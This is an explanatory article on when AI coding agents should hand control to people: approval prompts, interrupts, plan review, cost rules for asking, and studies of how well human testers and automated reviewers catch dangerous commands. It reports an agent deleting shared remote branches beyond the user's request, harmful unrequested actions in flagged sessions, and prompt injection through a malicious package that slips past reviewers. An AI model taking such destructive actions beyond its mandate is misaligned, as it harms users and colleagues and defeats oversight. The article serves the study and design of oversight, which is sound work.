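# When AI agents should hand control to people: approvals, interruptions, overrides and how to measure them

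## How control passes between an agent and a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands or sending emails, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Besides giving wrong answers, as a chatbot can, an agent can mistakenly delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide when a person should approve an action before it happens, answer a question, stop the agent, or finish the job by hand.

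Engineers call most transfers of control between an agent and a person "human in the loop". *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point where the program pauses to get permission, clarification or other input from a person. This definition leaves out cases where a person steps in when the agent has not paused.

### An agent at work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a small example of an agent going too far, adapted from the company's internal incident log. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches".

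A repository stores a software project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of work within it, where a developer can try changes without affecting everyone else, and old branches accumulate. Each developer has a local copy of the repository on their own machine, and the team shares a remote copy on a server, so "old branches" could mean stale ones on the user's laptop or stale ones on the server that colleagues may still want. The agent listed the remote branches, built a text pattern to match the ones it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

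Listing the branches was one tool call, an action an agent takes through software, and the deletion was another. The model cannot delete anything itself. It requests a tool with certain inputs, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that this cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Most human control depends on the gap between the request and its execution, when the harness can hold the request, show it to a person and run it only if the person agrees. If the person refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

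A turn is the stretch of work between an agent starting and stopping, whether it stops because it finished, because it asked a question or because a person interrupted it. The whole clean-up, from the typed request to the agent's closing report, is one turn, even if it takes a dozen tool calls. Anthropic's guide for developers instead counts every round trip through the cycle as a turn, so a job with three rounds of tool calls and a closing message has four turns. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code times a turn as the whole stretch of work, which is the sense that matters for measuring how often people step in.

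### Where the branch clean-up can change hands

Suppose the same request comes in again, and the user has every kind of control available.

| Hand-over | Who starts it | Does the agent wait? | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The agent, by presenting a plan | Yes | Every step in the plan |
| Approval prompt | The harness, when a rule or setting calls for it | Yes | The proposed action, but none before it |
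| Question | The agent | Yes | A misreading, if the agent has not yet acted on it |
| Interrupt | The person | Only once the person has stopped it | Whatever has not yet run |
| Takeover | The person, or an agent that passes the task on | It has stopped work | All the remaining steps |
| Review after the fact | The person | No, it has finished | Nothing; the person can only undo |

Plan approval comes first. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read and explore but normally cannot edit source files until the user accepts a written plan, according to Anthropic. A plan for the clean-up might propose deleting remote branches with no new work for ninety days, and a user who noticed the word "remote" could object while every branch still existed. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back or accept it. On accepting, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. One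 option is to approve each edit. Another is to hand later actions to an automated reviewer, a second model that checks proposed actions in place of a person, in which case the user may never see the delete command. The block on editing source files during planning does not cover branch deletion, which is a shell command. Depending on the session's settings, the harness sends such commands to the automated reviewer or to the user, or in the most permissive sessions runs most of them unchecked.

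An approval prompt is narrower, since it concerns a single action. The harness compares each proposed tool call with the session's settings and any standing rules, which are permissions set in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. Listing the branches would usually go through without a prompt, but under Claude Code's Manual mode the user would see the deletion command and have to answer. According to Anthropic's guide to user input, an application can also let the user change the command before it runs, refuse it with a reason, or approve it and save the answer as a standing rule. The prompt shows the command rather than its effects, so a pattern that matches forty branches can look much like one that matches four.

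The agent might instead have asked whether the user meant local branches or shared ones. Claude Code sends questions through the same software route as approval prompts, and the agent waits for an answer to either. But a rule triggers an approval prompt even when the model sees no problem, whereas the model asks a question only if it notices that the request is unclear. In Anthropic's account of the incident, the agent went straight from the list to the deletion. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer, also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so a user who switches to it to avoid prompts will probably get fewer questions too.

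An interrupt requires the person to act first. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to redirect the agent mid-task, only one of which is an interrupt. Pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for instructions. If the person types a correction instead, the agent keeps working and reads it once the current tool calls finish. If the agent is deleting branches and the deletion takes two seconds, a typed "local ones only" would arrive too late. Pressing Escape would save only the branches that the server had not yet deleted, and only if somebody was watching.

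Suppose the user stops the agent after it has deleted half the branches, and decides to finish the job by hand instead of handing it back. This is a takeover. The user now controls every remaining step, but first has to work out what the agent deleted. Claude Code's session file, which records each message, tool call and result, would help with that. The agent can also start a takeover by reporting that it cannot finish and passing the whole task to a person.

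Review after the fact slows the agent least, and it works well for some actions. Claude Code has a setting that lets it edit files without asking for approval each time, and the user reads the changes afterwards. It also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back. These copies cover only files. Anthropic warns that they cannot undo actions on remote systems, and deleting a shared branch is one such action. A colleague who still has a copy of the branch could restore it, but the user can't rely on that.

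### Override, interrupt and escalation

Writers often use "override", "interrupt" and "escalation" as if they were interchangeable. An override is when a person rejects or changes a decision that the agent proposed or made. An interrupt is when a person stops an agent while it is working. An escalation is when the agent or the system passes a decision, or a whole task, to a person.

In the clean-up, an approval prompt for the deletion is an escalation of one action. Refusing the deletion or narrowing the pattern is an override. If the user hits Escape on seeing the word "remote", without having been asked anything, that is an interrupt. A typed correction that the agent picks up between tool calls is an override, because it changes a decision without stopping the work. An automated reviewer that blocks the deletion has not overridden anything in this sense, since no person took part. In auto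 mode, the harness reports the block to the agent, which looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to prompting the user, which is an escalation.

Software documentation adds to the confusion. LangGraph, a library for building agents, has a function named interrupt, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the guide to its developer kit, uses "interruptions" for tool calls waiting for approval. In both cases the software has paused itself to ask a person something, so these are approval prompts or questions. A team that counted these pauses as interrupts could report thousands in a month when no person stopped an agent. The three rates also have different denominators (reviewed decisions for overrides, turns for interrupts, and either actions or tasks for escalations), so they cannot be compared directly.

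### How software carries out a pause

A person may answer a prompt in three seconds or may have gone home for the weekend, and the agent's work has to survive either. LangGraph's interrupt function shows how this is done. A developer writes the agent as a graph of steps, known as nodes, and calls the function at the point where a person should decide. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the documentation from the company behind LangGraph, gives the sequence:

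1. The call halts the node by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors.
2. LangGraph saves the agent's state under an identifier for that piece of work. In a live service the state should go to lasting storage such as a database.
3. The application receives the request and shows it to a person. For the clean-up this could be the question "Delete these branches?" with the full list attached.
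4. The agent waits, with no time limit.
5. The application starts the graph again with the same identifier and the person's answer. LangGraph loads the saved state, and the answer comes back into the node as the result of the original call.

When the run resumes, the node that paused starts again from its first line, but nodes that finished before the pause do not run again. If the paused node had posted "starting the branch clean-up" to the team's chat before asking for approval, the team would get the message twice. LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the pause or in a node of their own, or else to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Deleting a branch by its exact name is close to idempotent, since a second attempt finds nothing to delete, but deleting by pattern is not, because a colleague may have created a new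 matching branch during the wait.

Other things can also change while a request waits for an answer. A branch that looked abandoned on Friday may have new work on it by Monday, but the approval was for Friday's list. LangChain advises checking the external state again after a long wait, before making the change.

Recording a person's answer can also introduce errors. When one node asks two questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions only by their order, so code that skips the first question on the second run can attach an answer to the wrong question. A developer can require a set format, such as a yes-or-no field with an optional note, and LangGraph will check the reply against it. Without a set format, LangGraph accepts any reply. LangChain's sample approval step, written in Python, goes ahead if the reply counts as true. Python counts any non-empty text as true, so a reply of "no"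 in text would approve the action. If a company keeps its approvals in a separate system, LangChain tells developers to treat the restart as a sign that the operator has come back and to look up the actual decision in that system.

Other products handle the wait differently. OpenAI's kit also resumes a run from its saved state, and it passes requests from agents working under other agents up to the outermost run, where a person can answer them. In AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the screens people use, the run ends at the pause and a new one begins with the person's answers, as AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes. Claude Code can keep its process running while it waits, or shut down and resume later from the saved session. Cloudflare, which sells hosting for agents, expects some waits to last minutes and supports others that last months or years without keeping an agent running. A pause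 can therefore use very little computing, but it still takes up the person's time.

### What each stop costs

Stopping an agent for human review takes some of a person's attention and delays the work, but leaving out stops lets some errors go unchecked. Vorwerck (2026) gives Anthropic's view of this tradeoff in *Running auto mode in production*. Once sessions last for hours, or several run at the same time, a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck. Skipping the checks is faster, but it lets through prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), work that drifts beyond the request, and the occasional deletion of something a live service needed. People who answer prompt after prompt also stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. An extra prompt can therefore make later reviews less careful.

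Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, which sells auto mode, and the argument favours the product, but the company has acted on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, and recent versions of the software extend this to most interactive sessions on every plan. An automated reviewer would now usually check the branch clean-up before any person did.

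Stops also differ in how much harm they prevent. A prompt before the agent lists the branches prevents none, because listing them doesn't change anything. If the agent instead asks just before the deletion and names the branches, the user might spend perhaps half a minute and save weeks of somebody's work. Whether a stop is worth having depends on how likely the error is, how much harm it would do, and how often the person asked would catch it.

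## When asking a person is worth the cost

Those three quantities and the time and delay of asking are enough to write a rule for a single action. Suppose an agent proposes a tool call, and the harness can either run it or hold it for a person to review. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and c the loss from the time and delay of a review. The reviewer stops a share r of harmful actions (the catch rate) and refuses a share f of harmless ones (the false alarm rate). Each mistaken refusal causes a loss B in lost or repeated work.

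Running the action without review costs pL on average. Asking costs c whatever the answer. The reviewer also misses some harmful actions, which adds p(1 − r)L, and refuses some harmless ones, which adds (1 − p)fB. The average cost of asking is therefore

c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fB

Asking is worthwhile when this total is smaller than pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves

prL > c + (1 − p)fB

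The left side is the loss a review prevents on average, and the right side is the cost of the review, including its mistakes.

### A cheap review and a weak reviewer

Suppose a wrongly deleted branch would cost 1,000 dollars to rebuild, and a review takes two minutes from someone whose time costs 60 dollars an hour, so c is 2 dollars. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and raises no false alarms, asking is worth the cost once p exceeds 2/900, which is about 0.22%, or one action in 450. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a figure from a study of human approval that the next section covers, the cut-off rises to 2/136, which is about 1.5%, or one action in 68. False alarms raise both cut-offs, to roughly 0.33% and 2.2% if the reviewer also refuses 5% of harmless actions at a cost of 20 dollars each.

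An agent should ask a weak reviewer fewer questions than a careful one. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of harm and an expected loss of $10. A careful reviewer reduces that loss by $9, for a review that costs $2. A weak reviewer reduces it by only $1.36 at the same cost and leaves $8.64 of expected loss, so the team would do better not to ask.

Other safeguards are worth more when review leaves more expected loss. Suppose a backup would halve the cost of a bad deletion. With the careful reviewer, 1 dollar of expected loss remains per action, so the backup saves 50 cents. With the weak reviewer, 8.64 dollars remain, so it saves 4.32 dollars. A team that finds its reviewers miss most harmful actions should usually spend money on backups, narrower permissions or automated tests before it adds approval prompts.

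### Refusing without asking

The harness can also refuse the action outright. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out how a program should choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and offered to show the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help.

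Horvitz gave a value to acting and to doing nothing, both when the user wants help and when the user doesn't. Weighting these values by the probability that the user wants help gives an expected value for acting and another for doing nothing, and the two are equal at one threshold probability. Asking usually annoys people less than unwanted help does, but is worth less to them than getting wanted help straight away. Adding it as an option therefore typically produces two thresholds. The agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one.

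The same comparison works for the branch deletion. Suppose refusing a harmless deletion costs 20 dollars and the reviewer raises no false alarms. With the careful reviewer, the cheapest choice is to run the action when the chance of harm is below 0.22%, ask between 0.22% and 15%, and refuse above 15%. With the weak reviewer, asking is cheapest only between about 1.5% and 2.0%, so at almost all probabilities the harness does better by deciding without a person.

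Horvitz also explained why a fixed threshold for acting works poorly. The threshold should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more damage, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because inaction then does more harm. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly, and Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set directly still implies some set of values. Anyone can check a standing rule by working out what it implies. For example, if a review costs 2 dollars and catches 90% of mistakes, a rule requiring review of every 50-dollar purchase breaks even only if about 4.4% of those purchases are mistakes.

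### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers who built machines to read printed characters faced a simpler form of this problem in the 1950s. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the recognition system with the lowest overall risk. In a rejection, the machine declined to answer, typically so that a slower method or a person could take over. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between error and rejection rates.

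*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of c, the machine should answer only when it gives one answer a probability above 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it answers if that probability is above 80% and otherwise rejects. This is the approval rule with a perfect reviewer (r = 1, f = 0) and an error loss of 1. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that rejection is never worthwhile if its loss is too high. With two answers, this happens once c exceeds one half, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

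Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case a model passes to a person, which assumes the person is equally accurate on all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the person's expected error on each case, and called the result learning to defer. They gave the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on a form without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the model should give its own answer despite its low confidence. They also proved that the fixed-penalty approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person's expected error is the same for every case.

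Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated that when all errors cost the same and asking is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. A designer can add a cost for each query. They also found a problem with the obvious method of training the model alone, estimating how reliable the model and the person are, and picking whichever looks better. In their constructed example, the person handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model that tries to fit both groups fits neither, although it could have specialised in the smaller group and left the rest to the person.

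For approvals, r therefore depends on the action as well as the reviewer. The same developer might notice a wrong email recipient at a glance but miss that a text pattern matches forty branches too many. When several people are available, the agent's operator also has to choose whom to ask. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes work that extends the method to several experts.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from classification tasks. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers because real decision data was hard to get, and Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts for their chest X-ray test. In both setups, the person who takes over a case decides it from scratch. An approver instead sees a command the agent has already chosen and only has to press a button to allow it. A doctor's diagnostic accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often the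 same doctor would stop a bad proposal.

### What the usual triggers stand for

Few teams calculate p and L for each action. Instead, they choose triggers, which are conditions under which the agent should ask a person. Most of the common triggers are rough substitutes for p or L. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, has the agent ask when its confidence in the next action drops below a threshold, when the action has irreversible side effects, or when the agent is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit.

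| Trigger | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | A higher L, because nobody can undo the harm | Deleting the only copy of a branch |
| Reach beyond the user's own systems | A higher L, and often a higher p, since the agent knows less about what other people need | Deleting a branch that a colleague uses |
| Expense | A higher L, at least up to the amount spent | Renting fifty servers |
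| Novelty | A higher p, or one that nobody has measured | Running a command for the first time in a repository |
| Low confidence | A higher p, if the agent's confidence tracks its errors | Guessing which of two files the user meant |

Because the rule multiplies p by L, a trigger based on only one of them will often ask for approval unnecessarily. An agent that asks before every irreversible action will ask before emailing a thank-you note. One that asks whenever it is unsure may ask which of two names to give a temporary file, even though the choice hardly matters. Deleting shared branches by pattern is high in both p and L, so it deserves a prompt far more than the email or the file name.

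*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, assigns penalties to wrong decisions about which agent actions to send to a person. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. The penalty was 50 units for letting an action run that should have been blocked, 5 for letting one run that needed approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to a person. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Turan then looked for the risk score above which escalating actions would minimise these penalties, and found that the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

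The cost figures and the choice of actions explain much of this. At 50 to 1, escalation is worthwhile once an action has a 2% chance of belonging in the blocked group. Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases, and 31 of the 125 actions belonged in that group. Running all 125 unreviewed would cost about 14.5 units per action, against about 0.6 for escalating them all. Ordinary coding work presumably contains a much smaller share of actions that should be blocked. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the answer. Turan also calculates the costs as if the reviewer catches every bad action, which makes escalation look better than it would be with real people.

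Reviewers may not even agree on which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, and agreement among the roles was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a team will have to decide what it counts as harm before it can estimate p.

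### When a confidence threshold means something

A trigger based on low confidence works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions it rates at a 1% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance of harm to a group of deletions that in fact go wrong 1% of the time. The 0.22% cut-off for the careful reviewer is still correct, but the harness would run all the deletions without asking because the model's estimate is ten times too low. The expected loss would be $10 per deletion. Asking would have cost $3, with $2 for the review and $1 for the expected harm that the reviewer misses.

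Lowering the threshold does not always fix this. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) pointed out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's proof that the reject rule is the best possible depends on knowing the probabilities exactly. They constructed a two-class example in which the estimates were too high for one class and too low for the other. No single threshold gave the right decisions, but a separate threshold for each class did. They also tested this on images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell, sorting 5,820 test pixels into five kinds of land cover. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one across rejection rates up to 20%.

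That comparison is biased towards separate thresholds, because the researchers tuned them on the same test pixels they used to report the results, and five adjustable numbers can fit a set of data more closely than one. The reasoning for separate thresholds still applies to agents, because a model might be overconfident about shell commands and too cautious about file edits. An operator would then want a different threshold for each kind of tool call.

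Calibration matters most near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that if a machine has an 80% threshold, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, since the machine answers in both cases. But the cut-offs for agent actions can be fractions of a percent, where evidence is scarce. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a team would need to see about 1,350 similar actions without a single harmful one to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 0.22%.

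The confidence threshold in *A2H* applies to the probability of the agent's next planned action. That probability can be close to 1 even when the agent has misinterpreted what the user wants, which is one possible explanation of the branch incident.

The agent's record on similar tasks is a safer input. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) considers a robot that has just failed and must either make the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is 59%, but this depends on how much loss a question adds. If a question adds 1 unit, the robot should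 ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%, and if a question adds 10 units, it should never ask. The calculation uses the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that usually misdiagnoses a fault should still ask even if another program could diagnose it easily.

### Decisions that belong to a person

In the cases so far, an action was harmful whether or not anyone was asked, and the person's job was to spot the harm. When an action requires consent, the user's agreement determines whether it is harmful. Suppose an agent booking a medical appointment is about to send the user's health records to a new clinic. This is fine if the user agrees, but it is a breach of privacy if nobody asked, even if the user would have said yes. A prediction of the user's answer can't replace the answer, however accurate it is, so the likelihood that the user would agree doesn't determine whether the agent should ask.

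Authority raises the same difficulty. If only the finance director may sign contracts for a company, an agent that signs one has exceeded its authority, even if the terms are excellent. Preference is a weaker reason to ask. An agent choosing between a cheap flight and an early one can often guess from past trips, and many people would rather accept the guess than answer another question. But someone writing a condolence letter may want to choose the words personally, even if the agent would have picked the same ones.

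*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. The agent compares benefits and drawbacks only among the options its permissions allow. If it does not know whether it has authorization, it may not take an external action, however good the expected result. It may still ask for authorization, and it may always stay silent.

### Losses too rare to estimate

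The rule also works poorly for very rare, very large losses. Suppose an action could lose a company 10 million dollars, and a review that costs 2 dollars would catch the problem 90% of the time. If the chance of the loss is one in a million, the review prevents 9 dollars of expected loss and is worth doing. If the chance is one in ten million, it prevents only 90 cents and isn't. No ordinary company could tell these two cases apart from its records, because even showing that the chance is no higher than one in a million would take about three million actions without a loss. The size of the loss is also hard to estimate, since the cost of a leaked customer database depends on lawsuits and lost business that nobody can foresee. And an average is a poor guide when one bad outcome would close the company, because the money saved by skipping reviews could not make up for that.

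*Proactive Service Agents* handles severe losses by capping the chance that a loss exceeds a chosen size. The cap prevents many small conveniences from outweighing the risk of ruin. But checking whether an action stays under the cap requires an estimate of the chance of ruin, which nobody has.

### Actions that always need approval

Because of this gap, some designers prefer a fixed list to a calculation. *A2H* marks irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, as always requiring approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing the points that require a person's permission into the application's specification and having software outside the agent enforce them, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent restraining itself. An agent that has misread a request, or is following instructions hidden in a web page, then cannot bypass the check by assigning a low probability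 of harm. An auditor can also read a list and test whether the software obeys it, which is much harder with a threshold on a model's internal estimate.

The cost-based objection to lists is that they send reviewers harmless actions along with dangerous ones. If a list sends a reviewer 500 harmless actions a day at 2 dollars each, the company spends 1,000 dollars a day without preventing any harm, and uses up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous actions. Putting an action on the list also doesn't make it safe. At a catch rate of 0.136, reviewers would still approve more than 86% of harmful actions. Even a 90% catch rate is poor protection against an action that could destroy the company, so it would be better to make the agent unable to take it.

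Both views have a place if the list is short. It should include decisions that need someone's consent or authority and the few actions whose worst outcome nobody can estimate. The cost rule can cover the rest. In the branch clean-up, deleting branches on the shared server belongs on the list, because the work may be a colleague's and the user may have no right to discard it. But the agent should delete a stale branch on the user's own laptop without asking if the branch also exists on the server, because the user can get it back in a minute.

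## What people catch when they approve actions

The 13.6% catch rate in the branch example comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Planting a known bad item among real ones to measure a catch rate is called a seeded test.

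Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) refused the command. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
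| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. If they had seen only the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, they would have stopped 6, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 5% of the commands the reviewer missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the testers and the reviewer tended somewhat to miss the same commands. A person who received very few prompts might look harder at each one, but the experiment did not test this.

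Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. For the 1,000-dollar branch and the 2-dollar review, that drop raises the chance of harm at which asking is worth the cost from 1.2% to 4%. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how it chose the moment for the swap or how many testers were in the late group.

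### How far the result carries

Anthropic published the result to justify a product change, in an announcement that describes the commands only as clearly dangerous. The result depends heavily on which commands are tested. On a different set of dangerous tasks, which involved damage to files, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that auto mode blocked the harmful command only 3.9% of the time. The 89% and the 13.6% are therefore both results for one list of commands.

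With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points, so chance is not a serious worry. It is harder to say how the testers differ from developers at work. They weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and developers at work face deadlines that the testers did not.

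The experiment also tested only one kind of prompt, a shell command with a button to allow it. Someone who misses a dangerous command might still notice an email addressed to the wrong customer. The experiment measured only how often testers caught dangerous commands. The announcement gives no figures for how often they refused harmless ones or how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and the cost rule requires both.

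Anthropic also has evidence from people working on their own code. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the gap would change without either mode becoming safer.

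Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded on his weblog the day after the announcement. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that making people click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about prompt injection. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a second package that steals data. A person would probably approve the command too, since it looks like ordinary set-up. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, which the cost rule also supports when reviewers are weak.

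In March 2026, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and its August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if someone deliberately checking a few important changes catches far more than the testers did. That seems likely, but the experiment did not measure it.

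### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March account, and 97% by August. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch harmful actions, because it depends mostly on what the agent proposes. Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is harmful. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only that one, approves 99%. A reviewer with the testers' catch rate approves about 99.9% and misses most of the harmful actions, but a team would struggle to tell the two apart by approval rate. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer bad proposals, or the two figures may cover different groups of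 users.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single actions, which Anthropic treats as a sign that people look more closely at plans. That may well be true, since a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and is written in ordinary language. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A developer may send one back as a normal way of asking for a revision, because it uses the wrong library or leaves out the documentation. A shell command halfway through a task offers less to disagree with. The 39% rejection rate does show that users are willing to say no, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

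Surveys measure attention more directly, though the answers tend to be flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. About 77% said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. If these answers are accurate, a person can approve nearly everything and still save some attention for the requests that matter. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do this, although their command was clearly dangerous.

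Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can't replace close review of actions, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

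Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents tended to review actions less carefully. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to skip close review when approving destructive commands, changes to live systems or access to sensitive data. The sample is rough because the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as rushed, duplicated or otherwise unreliable, and all the answers are self-reports.

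### When the prompt never appears

A catch rate covers only the actions that reach a reviewer, and many users have set up their agents so that most actions don't reach one. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule that allows shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

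Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python program that deletes the repository. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the percentages are of all active users, in which case nearly half have in effect stopped reviewing shell commands, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users have.

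Rules are one of several ways to bypass the prompts. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. If half of an agent's harmful commands bypass the prompt and the user catches 13.6% of the rest, review stops fewer than 7% of them overall. An administrator who measured only the answers to prompts would miss the harmful commands that bypassed them.

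One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave the usual reason for skipping prompts, which is that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. But broad approval rules can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and concluded that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, with some overlap, the user had approved a prompt that revealed too little, such as a request to run a set-up script that gave the script's routine-looking name but not its contents. Someone who reads every prompt can therefore still approve a harmful command. These counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people mostly report agents when something breaks.

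Auto mode partly reverses these choices. It keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, but suspends broad ones until the user leaves auto mode, so the commands they cover go to the automated reviewer. A user or administrator can also write rules that block a class of actions even if someone asks for one.

### Rules that people write in advance

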